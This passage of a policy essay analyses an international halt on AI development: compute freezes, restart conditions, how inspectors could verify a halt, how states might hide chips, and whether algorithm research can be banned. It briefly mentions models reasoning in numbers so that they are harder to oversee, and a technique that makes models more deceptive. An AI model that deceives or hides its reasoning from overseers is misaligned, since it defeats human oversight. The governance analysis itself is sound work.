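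The AI Futures Project's model of AI progress suggests that the effect could be large. With Kokotajlo's settings, AI automates coding in 2030 and superintelligence follows 16 months later. If the compute for experiments and training had stopped growing at the start of 2027, automated coding would come in 2039, and superintelligence would take more than five years after that. The delay depends heavily on when the growth stops. Such a freeze would fall well short of a halt, since superintelligence would still arrive in the 2040s, but it might be easier to maintain than a ban on research.

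Davidson leans towards starting with hardware fixed and software advancing slowly, because this keeps options open. If software progress turns out to be too dangerous, governments can switch on more chips later. Governments that had already built up an enormous stock of chips would find it much harder to reduce it, because they would have to destroy chips that people had paid for and depended on.

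The drawback is that better methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips, which have to be smuggled. Developers short of chips would also be drawn to efficient methods that are harder to oversee, such as having models reason in numbers instead of words. Davidson thinks researchers will eventually have to learn to align such systems, but that it would be a pity to start with them.

These arguments count for less under Plan S, which would restrict research as well. A limit on chips would mainly be insurance in case some research continued despite the restrictions. If research continued at half speed, holding the stock of chips constant would cut the ten-year jump from 3,350-fold to 243-fold.

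### Enhancing human intelligence

A reader who asked why Plan S left out human enhancement thought enhancement was the best use of a long halt. The reader argued that people shouldn't make an important and irreversible decision while drunk or tired, and that everyone alive now is similarly impaired compared with what humans could become. If alignment is far beyond present researchers, it may be better to leave it to smarter and wiser people.

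The *AI 2040* author who replied wasn't convinced that smarter people would be more careful, because many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic are already very intelligent and are building AI as fast as they can. A generation of enhanced children might just build superintelligence sooner. The reader, however, expected most enhanced people to want to stop anyone who tried to build it.

They also disagreed about timing. The reader had in mind raising the whole population's IQ by three standard deviations, or about 45 points. The author thought this was almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely within 60, even if a ban on AI held for a century, because most people would have to accept the technology first.

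A small group of enhanced researchers could come sooner. One participant thought that selecting embryos or altering their genes would very likely add two standard deviations in the first generation, and quite possibly three to six. The main doubt was whether the genetic effects keep adding up at that scale. Another participant, who had co-written a proposal to edit adults' genes, now called it "very overly optimistic" but expected changes to embryos to work within a couple of decades. Adult brains are a harder target because many of their connections are already fixed. Nobody in the discussion offered much evidence that brain implants would do better, and one *AI 2040* author did not expect them to add three or four standard deviations.

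Enhancing embryos so that they grow up to be better alignment researchers is a reason to want a halt of several decades, but it would not make a halt more likely to last. If the technique is ready in 20 years and the first children need another 25 to grow up and train, the halt would have to last about 45 years before they could help. Even a deal with only a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year would have about a 40 percent chance of lasting that long.

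### Who decides that development may resume

Plan S has several versions, with different conditions for restarting development. Larsen mentions progress on alignment, lie detectors, intelligence enhancement and human uploads, which are working copies of a person's brain in a computer. Lie detectors would help governments trust one another, and enhanced or uploaded people might be better judges, but only progress on alignment bears directly on whether the next model would be safe.

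Even that evidence would be incomplete, because researchers would have tested their methods only on old models. Governments could reduce the uncertainty by restarting in stages. They would permit one training run slightly above the old frontier, let outside researchers study the result for a year or two, and only then consider another. Plan S would then closely resemble Plan A, but without the huge build-up of chips.

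Somebody would have to judge the results. AI companies would profit from a restart, while officials whose agency existed to enforce the halt might be slow to recommend ending it. In the *AI 2040* discussion, the reader who wanted to dismantle the supply chain imagined how regulators would cope under Plan A. In this scenario, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new technique, and its models get subtly smarter. The American institute in charge has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they worried that an ocean data centre would harm fish. By the time tests suggest the technique makes models more deceptive, everyone has copied it, and heads of government must decide whether a worrying score justifies a confrontation. The story is a caricature, but in a restart under Plan S, similar people would have to weigh similar evidence.

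The American and Chinese vetoes in MIRI's draft would protect the halt against one impatient government. But if either government became convinced that it was safe to go ahead and couldn't persuade the other, it could resume only by leaving or breaking the agreement. One *AI 2040* author imagined restart talks in 2040 "dragging on and on" while a secret project caught up. Friedman's suggestions for a more gradual agreement include outside dispute resolution and fixed withdrawal periods, which would at least give a frustrated government steps to take before leaving.

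Development might also restart because diplomacy had failed. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 1 December 2026) sets out the AI Futures Project's current advice, which is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate either Plan A or Plan S. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years, so a review after a year or two would presumably find it too early to resume. But if the talks fail and China's leadership "seems determined to race to superintelligence come what may", the advice is to restart development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Applying that condition means judging what Chinese leaders intend, and American officials who never liked the pause would be tempted to decide early that it had been met.

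## How a halt could be verified

If the United States and China halted AI development together, each would suspect the other of continuing in secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a working paper led by researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, splits verification into two tasks. For a halt, inspectors would have to confirm that known data centres are not training new models and that nobody has a large hidden stock of chips for training them.

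In a known data centre, inspectors can count the chips, measure electricity use and examine the computing jobs being run. To find a hidden one, governments have to combine sales records, energy data, satellite images and information from people willing to talk.

### Counting the known chips

Inspectors would start with a register of every AI chip's serial number, owner and location. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a global register as part of a "Compute Pause Button". Sellers would have to check who their customers are, and each chip would have a documented chain of custody from the factory onwards.

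Inspectors then compare the register with what is in the building. They don't need to examine every chip. If a share *f* of the registered chips is missing, a random sample of *n* chips will include at least one missing chip with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of the chips in a data centre of 100,000 are missing, inspectors who check a sample of 300 have a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss. If only 100 chips are missing, they need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance.

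Chips could also help prove where they are. A trusted computer sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. This check doesn't require a visit, but it reveals only a rough location, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the reply.

MIRI's draft agreement provides for continuous monitoring at declared sites through methods such as resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and devices fitted to the chips. Members can also request a challenge inspection of a site they suspect. A guilty government might refuse to let inspectors in, but Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat refusal as itself a breach, just as nuclear inspectors can presume the worst of a country that won't cooperate.

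### Checking what the chips are doing

Training a model puts a heavier load on a data centre's network than running one. During training, thousands of chips update the same parameters and must constantly share their adjustments. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full set of adjustments is about a terabyte, at one byte each. When a finished model is running, each rack (a cabinet of closely connected chips) can usually process requests by itself, and little more than text goes in and out.

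The AI Futures Project suggests removing the fast network between racks and limiting the speed of the remaining one. Inspectors can see that the cables are gone. At 10 megabytes a second, a terabyte takes about 28 hours to send, while a fragment of text takes less than a millionth of a second. The speed limit would be awkward for models that handle video, though. Researchers also keep finding ways to train with less communication, but nobody knows how well those would work for a frontier model.

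Power meters give a rough total of the work a data centre's chips have done. If electricity use suggests 60 units of work in a day and the operator's records account for only 40, a third of the work is unexplained. Estimating work from electricity is hard because efficient and inefficient programs can use similar amounts of power. Baker and colleagues list improving these estimates among the problems researchers still have to solve.

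The most detailed check is to repeat a sample of the computations. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, on MIRI's website, describes a design in which network taps copy the data entering and leaving the racks. The operator keeps these records and gives inspectors only their hashes, short digital fingerprints that would change if anyone altered a record. Inspectors later choose some records at random, and an isolated computer repeats the calculations to check whether the results match.

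Inspectors would rely on the isolated computer to give an accurate answer, and the operator would rely on it to reveal nothing else. No chips exist that both countries trust, so *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes using repeated calculations and cross-checks instead.

Random sampling keeps the computing needed for this check fairly low. Suppose inspectors repeat one answer in a million. If an operator passes off three million false answers as genuine, inspectors have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of them. For a trillion-parameter model, three million answers of a thousand tokens each take about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is less than the smallest training run that MIRI's draft would oversee. Inspectors could therefore expect to notice this kind of cheating early if the taps record everything. They would still need the power meters to detect any calculation that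 bypassed the taps.

A commenter in the discussion under *A system overview* on LessWrong objects that computers often don't produce the same result twice. In the commenter's view, making every program on every machine repeatable would be slow and expensive, any software update could undo it, and companies would then have a strong incentive to keep serious work off the monitored machines. But Thinking Machines, an American AI company, reports losing only 5 percent of speed, and DeepSeek calls the loss minimal. The commenter accepts that researchers have already made a single model's answers repeatable. That is most of what a strict halt would require, since data centres would run a fixed list of existing models.

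Even good checks would produce false alarms. If inspectors tested 2,000 data centres every month and one test in a thousand wrongly suggested a breach, they would get 24 false alarms a year. Somebody would have to decide whether each alarm came from a faulty meter or a secret training run.

### Why a halt is easier to check than a slowdown

*Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, lists what countries might want to verify about one another's AI, including the properties of a training run, the safety tests a developer has carried out and their results, and how people use the finished model. Under a strict halt, inspectors mainly need to know whether anyone is training a new model.

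Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes the choice in similar terms. Inspectors can check that chips are used only for inference, which means running finished models, and that those models are permitted. This could support a worldwide pause on training. Or inspectors can check that training stays within agreed limits, which is arguably harder but lets some development continue. Lui warns against putting nearly all the effort into the first kind of check, because that would leave governments poorly equipped for an agreement that allows some training.

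Verifying a slowdown involves much more than verifying a halt, as Dean and Larsen (2026) show in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. In their example, a company cuts the share of its compute that goes to making AI more capable from 66 percent to 20 percent. To prove this, the company has to log every job on its chips, including who started it and which data it used. It then has to separate research that makes models more capable from research that doesn't, and Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define the difference precisely. They think their basic scheme would fail if companies had a reason to cheat, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent.

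An error of that size would be tolerable in their example, because a company that reported 20 percent and actually used 26 would still have slowed down a great deal. Under a halt, inspectors would have a simpler question to answer but much less room for error, because the target is zero and 6 percent of a large company's chips could train a powerful model.

MIRI's draft would also be less simple to verify, because inspectors would have to check that the smaller training runs it permits were what the operator said they were. Plan S might face the same problem if it allowed small runs for science or safety research.

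### How permitted use gives cover for training

Plan S would keep AI chips in use, which makes forbidden work harder to notice. A halt that switched off every chip would be easier to check, because an idle data centre uses very little electricity.

Reinforcement learning is the biggest difficulty for verification, because a model attempting practice tasks looks from outside much like a model answering customers. A company could hide the training by posing as its own customer. The step that changes the model's parameters needs fewer chips and could happen elsewhere, so inspectors who found nothing suspicious in a large data centre might still be looking at part of a training run.

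*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that developers could probably work around light checks because existing prototypes leave slack. Tougher measures could probably gain at least a year if governments introduced them early enough. That would be useful for a slowdown, but it is short compared with a halt meant to last a decade.

Under one of the tougher measures, inspectors would have to account for more than 95 percent of the computation that chips could have done. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the world's AI chips in 2029 have the combined power of about 200 million H100s. If inspectors accounted for 95 percent of the computation, the missing 5 percent would equal 10 million H100s, several times what the AI Futures Project expects any country to hide. This missing capacity would be scattered across many racks with slow connections, so it would be much less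 useful than a secret data centre of the same size. Still, even if governments caught every smuggler, there could be a serious gap in their monitoring of the data centres they already knew about.

Switching off chips that customers don't need would make the gap smaller, but Plan S would keep them running.

### Looking for hidden data centres

Governments would do better to look for missing chips than for secret data centers. A violator can divide its chips among several sites, and better methods for long-distance training could let those sites work on the same model. But only a few factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors can add up production, subtract the chips they have located, and ask about the rest.

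Trade records have already exposed one such gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had found servers holding only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The reporting doesn't prove that the other 50,000 or so went to China, but an investigator should start by tracing them.

Researchers outside government can do some of this work too. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace how restricted chips probably reach China. The routes included purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Kondi works for C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks.

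A register would also need to record who controls each chip, because a chip known to be in Malaysia could still be available to a developer in China. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, describes a gap in US export controls that let Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries buy restricted chips (FDD, 2026). Nobody knows exactly how many they bought.

Broken chips are another weak point. With the five-year average life assumed earlier, about 18 percent of chips fail every year. If the world had 200 million H100e, owners would report losing about 36 million a year. If 1.4 percent of those reports were false, 500,000 working H100e would disappear from the register. Inspectors would therefore have to see the broken chips, and preferably watch the owners destroy them.

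Electricity use can help reveal a large site. An H100 draws about 700 watts, and perhaps twice that with its server and cooling, so 500,000 of them need around 700 megawatts. That is most of the output of a typical nuclear reactor, and nearly all of that power ends up as heat. Newer chips use less power for the same computation. If a country divided the 500,000 H100s among 50 sites, each would need 14 megawatts, which is much less conspicuous. *AI 2040* also considers a secret Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam, which could use power that never reaches the public grid, but says the project would probably fail.

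Satellite images can show construction, power lines and cooling equipment, but ordinary data centres have these too. Baker and colleagues treat such images as a supplement to stronger methods.

People may be a better source, because a large secret project needs engineers, builders and officials. Suppose that each of 500 people who know about a project has a 0.1 percent chance of exposing it in any year, and that they act independently. The chance that at least one of them does so is

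1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39 percent

in the first year, and 92 percent over five years. If each person's yearly chance is only 0.01 percent, the five-year figure falls to 22 percent. A government that picked loyal staff and watched them closely could probably reduce it further, and nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth. Rewards and safe refuge for whistleblowers would help, as would intelligence agencies that can hack or intercept messages without the other country's consent.

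### How many chips could be hidden

Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects governments to trace about 98.5 percent of existing chips. Governments should be able to find most of the chips outside the giant data centres by using customer records from companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

The project estimates, in a passage quoted in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, that China could secretly acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent interval). This assumes that China begins a competent effort a year before the deal and that American policy is also competent. The United States might well suspect a covert project but would have no unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), before allowing for the chance that somebody discovers the covert project later. One branch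 of the scenario assumes a covert project of only about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25 percent of the world's stock in 2029. The team had differing intuitions about these estimates and remains very uncertain.

Epoch AI, an American research institute, used two methods to estimate how many chips had reached China in violation of US export controls by the end of 2025. One started from indictments and press investigations, which together alleged that almost 300,000 H100 equivalents had gone missing. The researchers had to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. They assumed a detection rate of about 25 percent, with a range from 10 to 80 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The other method multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell.

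Combining the two gave a median of 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Earlier estimates by other researchers were somewhat lower, but well within that range. The evidence is thin, because two cases, Megaspeed and an alleged $2.5 billion scheme involving employees of the server maker Supermicro, account for almost nine tenths of the chips in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. One more scheme of that size would change the estimate considerably.

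Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute was about 3 percent of the world's AI compute at the time. That is twice the share that the AI Futures Project expects to go untraced and 12 times the share in its covert-project branch. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range is 1.3 percent. If smugglers kept obtaining 3 percent of a growing stock, they would have 6 million H100 equivalents by 2029.

China couldn't necessarily hide its smuggled chips during a halt. Selling these chips is legal within China, and many dealers advertise them, so Chinese officials could find and declare a lot of them. If they declared four fifths, the undeclared share would fall to 0.6 percent. A halt would also put inspectors in Chinese data centres, which American export controls don't do. The chips smuggled by 2025 will matter less over time. If they last five years on average, about 360,000 of the 660,000 H100e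 would still work at the start of 2029, less than 0.2 percent of the scenario's world stock.

But smuggling didn't stop in 2025, and a government with a year's warning could hide chips much better than private dealers can. China also makes its own chips, and the United States would depend on Chinese records to count those made before inspectors arrived. The AI Futures Project's figure of 500,000 hidden chips is believable but seems optimistic. An American president deciding whether to sign should probably plan for a few million.

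### What a covert project could do with them

If each H100e does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, even the smallest of these hidden stocks, at 500,000 H100e, would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft in 83 minutes. It would finish a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the earlier trillion-parameter example, in a week.

A single run is only part of the danger, because a covert project that wanted superintelligence would also need years of experiments. By the AI Futures Project's estimate that a tenth of the compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, one that takes a year with *C₀* chips would take, with *C* chips,

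6^(log₁₀(C₀/C)) years.

The result depends heavily on *C₀*. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100e are used for AI research and development, so *C₀* could be set at 100 million. But that total is divided among competing companies. If a single company with 20 million could produce an explosion in a year, a hidden project would lag by much less.

| Hidden H100e | Share of world stock | Time for a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Explosion, if 100 million would take a year | Explosion, if 20 million would take a year |
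|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 17 days | 126 years | 36 years |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 7 days | 62 years | 18 years |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 2.3 days | 26 years | 7.5 years |
| 3 million | 1.5% | 28 hours | 15 years | 4.4 years |
| 6 million | 3% | 14 hours | 9 years | 2.6 years |

Under the assumption in the fourth column, a covert project with three million hidden H100e would need 15 years, which fits Alexander's report that a project with the untraced 1.5 percent would need more than a decade. Under the assumption in the last column, it would need less than five. A ten-year halt would be fairly safe from a covert project in the first case but in serious danger in the second.

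These figures come from applying a rough rule far beyond the tenfold change it describes. They also depend on the chips working together efficiently, none of them breaking, and the project starting with the leading companies' best methods. The training times could be shorter than those in the table, because Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* assumes about three times as much useful work per H100.

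Starting a halt earlier would help, because a covert project would have further to go before AI could automate its research. The AI Futures Project sets its deal in 2029, about a year before AI automates coding. In the discussion of further research, one participant defending the plan said that covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal came after AI had automated coding, and that starting even earlier than 2029 would be better.

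A hidden project could overtake the frontier more easily under Plan S than under Plan A. Plan A allows the monitored companies to keep improving their models, so a slow covert project might never catch up. Under Plan S the frontier barely moves, so a project that started level with it could be ahead after its first successful training run. The country that had followed the rules would then have only its existing models to respond with.

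### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and describe six layers of verification. Each could provide evidence of a breach even if others failed.

| Layer | How it would work | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their own activity | Some versions are common, but major security problems remain and some chips may need replacing |
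| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Could work with existing chips, though the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare physical measurements with the declared work | Could work with existing chips, but technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report breaches confidentially | Ready to set up, though nobody knows how well they would work |
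| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple and familiar, but people may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Already familiar, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible way round every obstacle they identified, and they think governments could eventually be confident in the results of verification. But they expect that a determined state could evade the technical layers until research progresses substantially. Only the layers that depend on people could start with little preparation. They warn that verification could leak secrets and concentrate power, so they would limit it to large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement that uses verification devices.

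Their scheme covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. MIRI's draft would require detecting much shorter training runs, because 5,000 H100s could reach its 10²⁴ FLOP limit in six days. Even once these methods work as intended, they may fall well short of verifying a halt with such a low limit.

Much of the equipment exists only as plans or prototypes. The hardware firm Amodo Design assessed 17 pieces of engineering that Plan A's approach requires and found only four under active development, according to the documentation for *Fides*, an open-source test version of a network tap. Amodo also tried to wipe a rack's memory, which would remove any traces of secret training. In an initial test, the wipe took about a day and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Alexander reports that the monitoring technology could be ready in one to two years, but only with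 much more work than is under way now.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that workable approaches exist, and that investing early would make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants the US government and industry to build test facilities and a fully verifiable data centre. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring other countries' compute without those countries' cooperation, which would be useful whether or not China signed an agreement.

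*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), a LessWrong post by David (in Somerville), argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. The data centres could restart as better tools became available, which MIRI's draft already allows. Plan S would let people keep using existing AI throughout, but governments could not safely allow that if the halt began now.

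## Whether research on algorithms can be banned

A halt that controls chips perfectly could still fail if researchers found more efficient training algorithms. Under MIRI's draft, the largest cluster that nobody has to register is sixteen H100s, which would take two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a new algorithm cut that by a factor of 120, somebody could train an equally capable model on those sixteen chips in two years without any inspector noticing.

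Besides stopping large training runs, Plan S would stop research into better algorithms, partly through a taboo like the one on human cloning. MIRI's draft relies more on law. The taboo and the law may both be unnecessary if researchers who can't train large models also can't find better algorithms.

### How far better algorithms depend on compute

To measure an improvement, researchers ask how much compute the old method would need to match the new one. If the old method needs 100 units and the new one needs 20, the gain is fivefold. Some improvements give roughly the same gain on models of every size, while others do little for a small model and a lot for a large one. Suppose a model's errors fall in proportion to C⁻ᵃ with the old method and C⁻ᵇ with the new one, where *C* is training compute and *b* is larger than *a*. The gain then grows in proportion to

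C^(1 − a/b).

If *a* is 0.06 and *b* is 0.1, a thousandfold increase in compute makes the gain 16 times as large.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for this pattern by training transformers and LSTMs, an older type of language model, at several sizes up to 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a low standard, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They extended the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold from all the innovations they counted. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale, while the other innovations together contribute a factor of 2.6.

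If that is right, limits on compute would slow research. Developers couldn't get the full benefit of a new method, and they might not recognise a good one because it would look unimpressive on a small model. A participant in the *AI 2040* discussion used a similar figure, about 90 percent, to explain why Plan A focuses more on chips than on small laboratories.

The extrapolation is very long, though. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. It also notes that models had recently improved for a year with little growth in training compute, and that better training data explains this more easily than scale does. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had too little data to test whether progress depends on scale.

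Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the role of data by training models on different combinations of public model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025, then comparing their scores on simple tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. The newest design and data together gave a 1.57-fold gain per year. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which can learn from a lot of mediocre text. But if data is a major source of progress, a group with modest hardware could keep making progress after large training runs had stopped.

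Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, also experimented on small models. Improvements they expected to work at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold, while those meant for large models made small ones worse. They concluded that hardware restrictions could slow progress but not stop it.

Their figures for the original transformer are more worrying for supporters of a halt. The transformer is the standard example of an invention whose benefits appear at large scale, yet the larger of the two versions Google's researchers described in 2017 took only 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. That is about 1/400 of the threshold at which oversight begins in MIRI's draft, and a single H100 could complete the training in about six and a half hours. Even at that size, the transformer roughly matched a rival system that used 50 times as much compute. A ban on large training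 runs would not have prevented the transformer's invention, though it would have stopped anyone from building today's models with it.

The next table shows how long researchers would need to make training 120 times as efficient, at several rates of progress. The last column shows the time needed if a ban slows research to a tenth of its normal speed, as in the Plan S story.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis for the rate | Without a research ban | With research at a tenth of the speed |
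|---|---|---|---|
| 1.17-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 30 years | 300 years |
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han | 11 years | 106 years |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, all gains | 6.5 years | 65 years |
| 3-fold | The rate MIRI's researchers use | 4.4 years | 44 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.1 years | 21 years |

Epoch AI's guess has an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Other estimates cluster around 3-fold, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this agreement is a coincidence, because some estimates measure the cost of training a model and others measure the cost of running one.

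The first row is the best case for people who think a research ban is unnecessary. It assumes that nobody invents anything like the transformer, and it leaves out gains from better data. In most of the other rows, a halt without a research ban would become unsafe within a decade. The dependence of algorithmic gains on scale wouldn't help much here, because sixteen H100s running for two years would do about 80 times as much computation as it took to train the 2023 models for which Gundlach and colleagues estimate such large gains.

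### Whether a small group could find a much better method

The table assumes steady progress, but a sudden discovery may be the greater danger. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks that researchers who can communicate freely will probably find and publish a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter quoted Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who thinks that progress towards human-level AI depends mainly on people who experiment with toy models and share the results. Byrnes expects that once they find the right approach, tens of thousands of groups and individuals will be able to train a superintelligence.

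The human brain is the best evidence that such a method exists. A person has heard and read perhaps a few hundred million words by the age of twenty, while a frontier model learns from tens of trillions of fragments of text. The comparison is a little unfair, since people also learn from what they see and do, and they start with brains shaped by evolution. It also doesn't show how to build a better learner, and AI researchers have known about the gap for decades without closing it.

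Small improvements are unlikely to produce a sudden jump. Most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave less than a twofold gain, and the gains overlapped. Multiplying them together predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient. To produce a sudden jump, a small group would need a breakthrough more on the scale of the transformer. Scher and colleagues worry that such a breakthrough could come with little warning, and that a completely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips.

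Under Plan S, a small group would also have better tools than earlier researchers had. Existing models could write its code, suggest experiments and produce training text. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, the small model DistilBERT learned from a larger one and kept 97 percent of its abilities, with about 3 percent of the compute. This technique mostly spreads existing abilities, since a student model rarely surpasses its teacher. Reinforcement learning can go further. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) attributes its recent success partly to language models having become good enough to solve some practice problems unaided. Anyone who starts from a capable open model can therefore skip the huge training run that produced it.

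### Banning experiments

MIRI's draft allows only approved methods in training runs above 10²² FLOP, so an unfamiliar method in one of these runs would be evidence of forbidden research. Smaller experiments are much harder to detect, and a single H100 could run for almost four months without reaching the limit. The draft still forbids these experiments if they would advance general-purpose AI too far, but governments would have to learn about them from people rather than by monitoring chips.

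In the summer of 1974, a group of prominent researchers published a letter asking colleagues to suspend some kinds of work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and biologists largely complied. Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974 genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (2023) calls it the first such letter in the history of science and compares it with the 2023 letter on AI. In February 1975, biologists met at Asilomar and replaced the pause with safety rules, which still prohibited a few experiments, such as copying genes for dangerous toxins. The US government made similar rules a condition of research funding in 1976, then gradually relaxed them as the work proved safer than many had feared.

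This is an encouraging precedent for a short pause. The biologists' pause lasted about seven months, in a small field that depended on public money and had almost no industry. They could describe the forbidden experiments precisely, and could learn about the danger by doing milder ones in secure laboratories. A halt to AI might have to last for decades against the wishes of some of the world's richest companies. The biologists' restraint also did not bind everyone, and a secret Soviet weapons programme was soon using genetic engineering to make germs more dangerous.

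### Limiting publication

A government could also allow research but stop researchers from spreading the results. MIRI's researchers suggest starting with limits on publication and funding, since most scientists want to obey the law and get paid. The reader who quoted Byrnes argued that nearly every important advance in machine learning spread because somebody shared it freely. For instance, Google published the transformer, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it.

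The strictest precedent is nuclear secrecy. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The law didn't keep the designs from spreading. Soviet spies had already obtained the plans for an American bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a copy in 1949. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources, and they produced a credible design in about three years.

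Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, largely because enriched uranium and plutonium are so hard to make. Advanced chips play a similar role in AI, but while even a brilliant bomb design needs several kilograms of uranium or plutonium, a better algorithm reduces the number of chips needed. A halt to AI development would therefore have to rely more on secrecy than nuclear nonproliferation ever did.

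Cryptography is a closer match, because it too consists of mathematics and software. Until 1996 the United States regulated exports of strong encryption as weapons exports. That didn't stop PGP, a free encryption program released by an American programmer in 1991, from spreading around the world. But anyone could run PGP on a home computer, whereas a new way of training frontier models is of little use without thousands of chips. Publication limits would therefore work best while the best methods still need a lot of hardware, and worst if frontier models could be trained with little hardware, which is the situation a research ban is meant to prevent.

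### Relying on professional norms

In "Why a research ban", on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that making it illegal to publish clever new algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and nearly all corporations, leaving the rest to police and intelligence agencies. By MIRI's estimates, the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and the top conferences attract about 70,000 people, so the remaining 0.1 percent would be about five of the researchers or 70 of the attendees. A group that small could still matter, since the transformer paper had only eight authors. But those eight worked openly at a rich company and could build on other people's published research. Outlaws would have little money and few colleagues, and would constantly risk arrest.

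Human cloning, the comparison in the Plan S story, shows that a taboo can last. Scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. Many countries then banned human cloning, and nobody is known to have produced a cloned baby. But the taboo isn't the only reason. Darnovsky (2018), in *First monkeys, and then us*, notes that the controversy faded partly because scientists couldn't clone monkeys, which Chinese researchers first did in 2018. The demand for cloned children is also small, and a cloner needs egg donors, surrogate mothers and a clinic.

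AI research has none of these obstacles. It can make people rich, it needs no patients, and a researcher can break the rules alone with a laptop and rented chips. The taboo on cloning is also narrower than the one in Plan S, because it covers only cloning to make babies, and work on cloned animals and cells has continued. Some biologists resisted anything broader, including Revel in *An Outright, Upfront Condemnation Of Cloning Research Is Premature*.

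Taboos also fail occasionally. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins he had genetically edited as embryos. Other scientists condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The norm recovered, and the harm was limited to a few children. Supporters of a halt think a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so they can't count on a second chance.

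A professional norm also affects only people, and AI agents can now do much of the routine work of research. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data look like ones automated researchers could find by trial and error. Companies could make their models refuse such work for customers, as they do with biological weapons, but nobody could reliably impose that rule on an open model running on someone's own chips.

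### Free speech, unclear boundaries and public knowledge

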